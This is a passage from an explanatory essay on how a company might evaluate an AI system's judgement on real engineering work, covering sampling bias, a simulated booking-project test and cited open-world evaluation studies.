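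Engineers might also save the projects that went well and forget the ones they abandoned. The company would then learn only how the AI system does on work that someone has finished, which is probably easier than the work as a whole. It could reduce this bias by choosing weeks at random and saving everything its engineers start in those weeks.

### Testing judgement inside a larger project

Some judgement is easier to test as part of a project with a clear final goal. The company could give the AI system a copy of its booking program, a fixed budget and a simulated crowd of customers, then ask it to increase the number of completed bookings. The system would have to decide which problems matter, how much to spend on each and when to give up on an idea. The company doesn't need to grade each decision, because it can count the completed bookings at the end.

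A good result would be much better evidence about product decisions than another hundred bug fixes. But the final count depends on both judgement and skill at carrying out decisions. If the system fails, it may have chosen the wrong problem, or chosen the right one and written bad code. An engineer can read its notes to find out which. The result also depends on how realistically the simulated customers behave.

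Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work, even though such tests are less rigorous and harder to repeat and compare than ordinary benchmarks. Two examples from one researcher's own job are rebuilding an interactive web page for a complicated economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues also test AI systems on real tasks in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. One result gave them an early warning that AI could flood app stores with spam, and they told Apple a month before publishing. A single attempt was useful there because they wanted to know whether a system could do something at all. The booking company wants to know how often its system would make a good product decision, and a single success would leave that very uncertain.

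According to the LessWrong proposal itself, these larger evaluations are very expensive in the worst case. The booking company could probably afford only two or three, and each would be worth buying only if its result might change whether the company fills the engineer's post.
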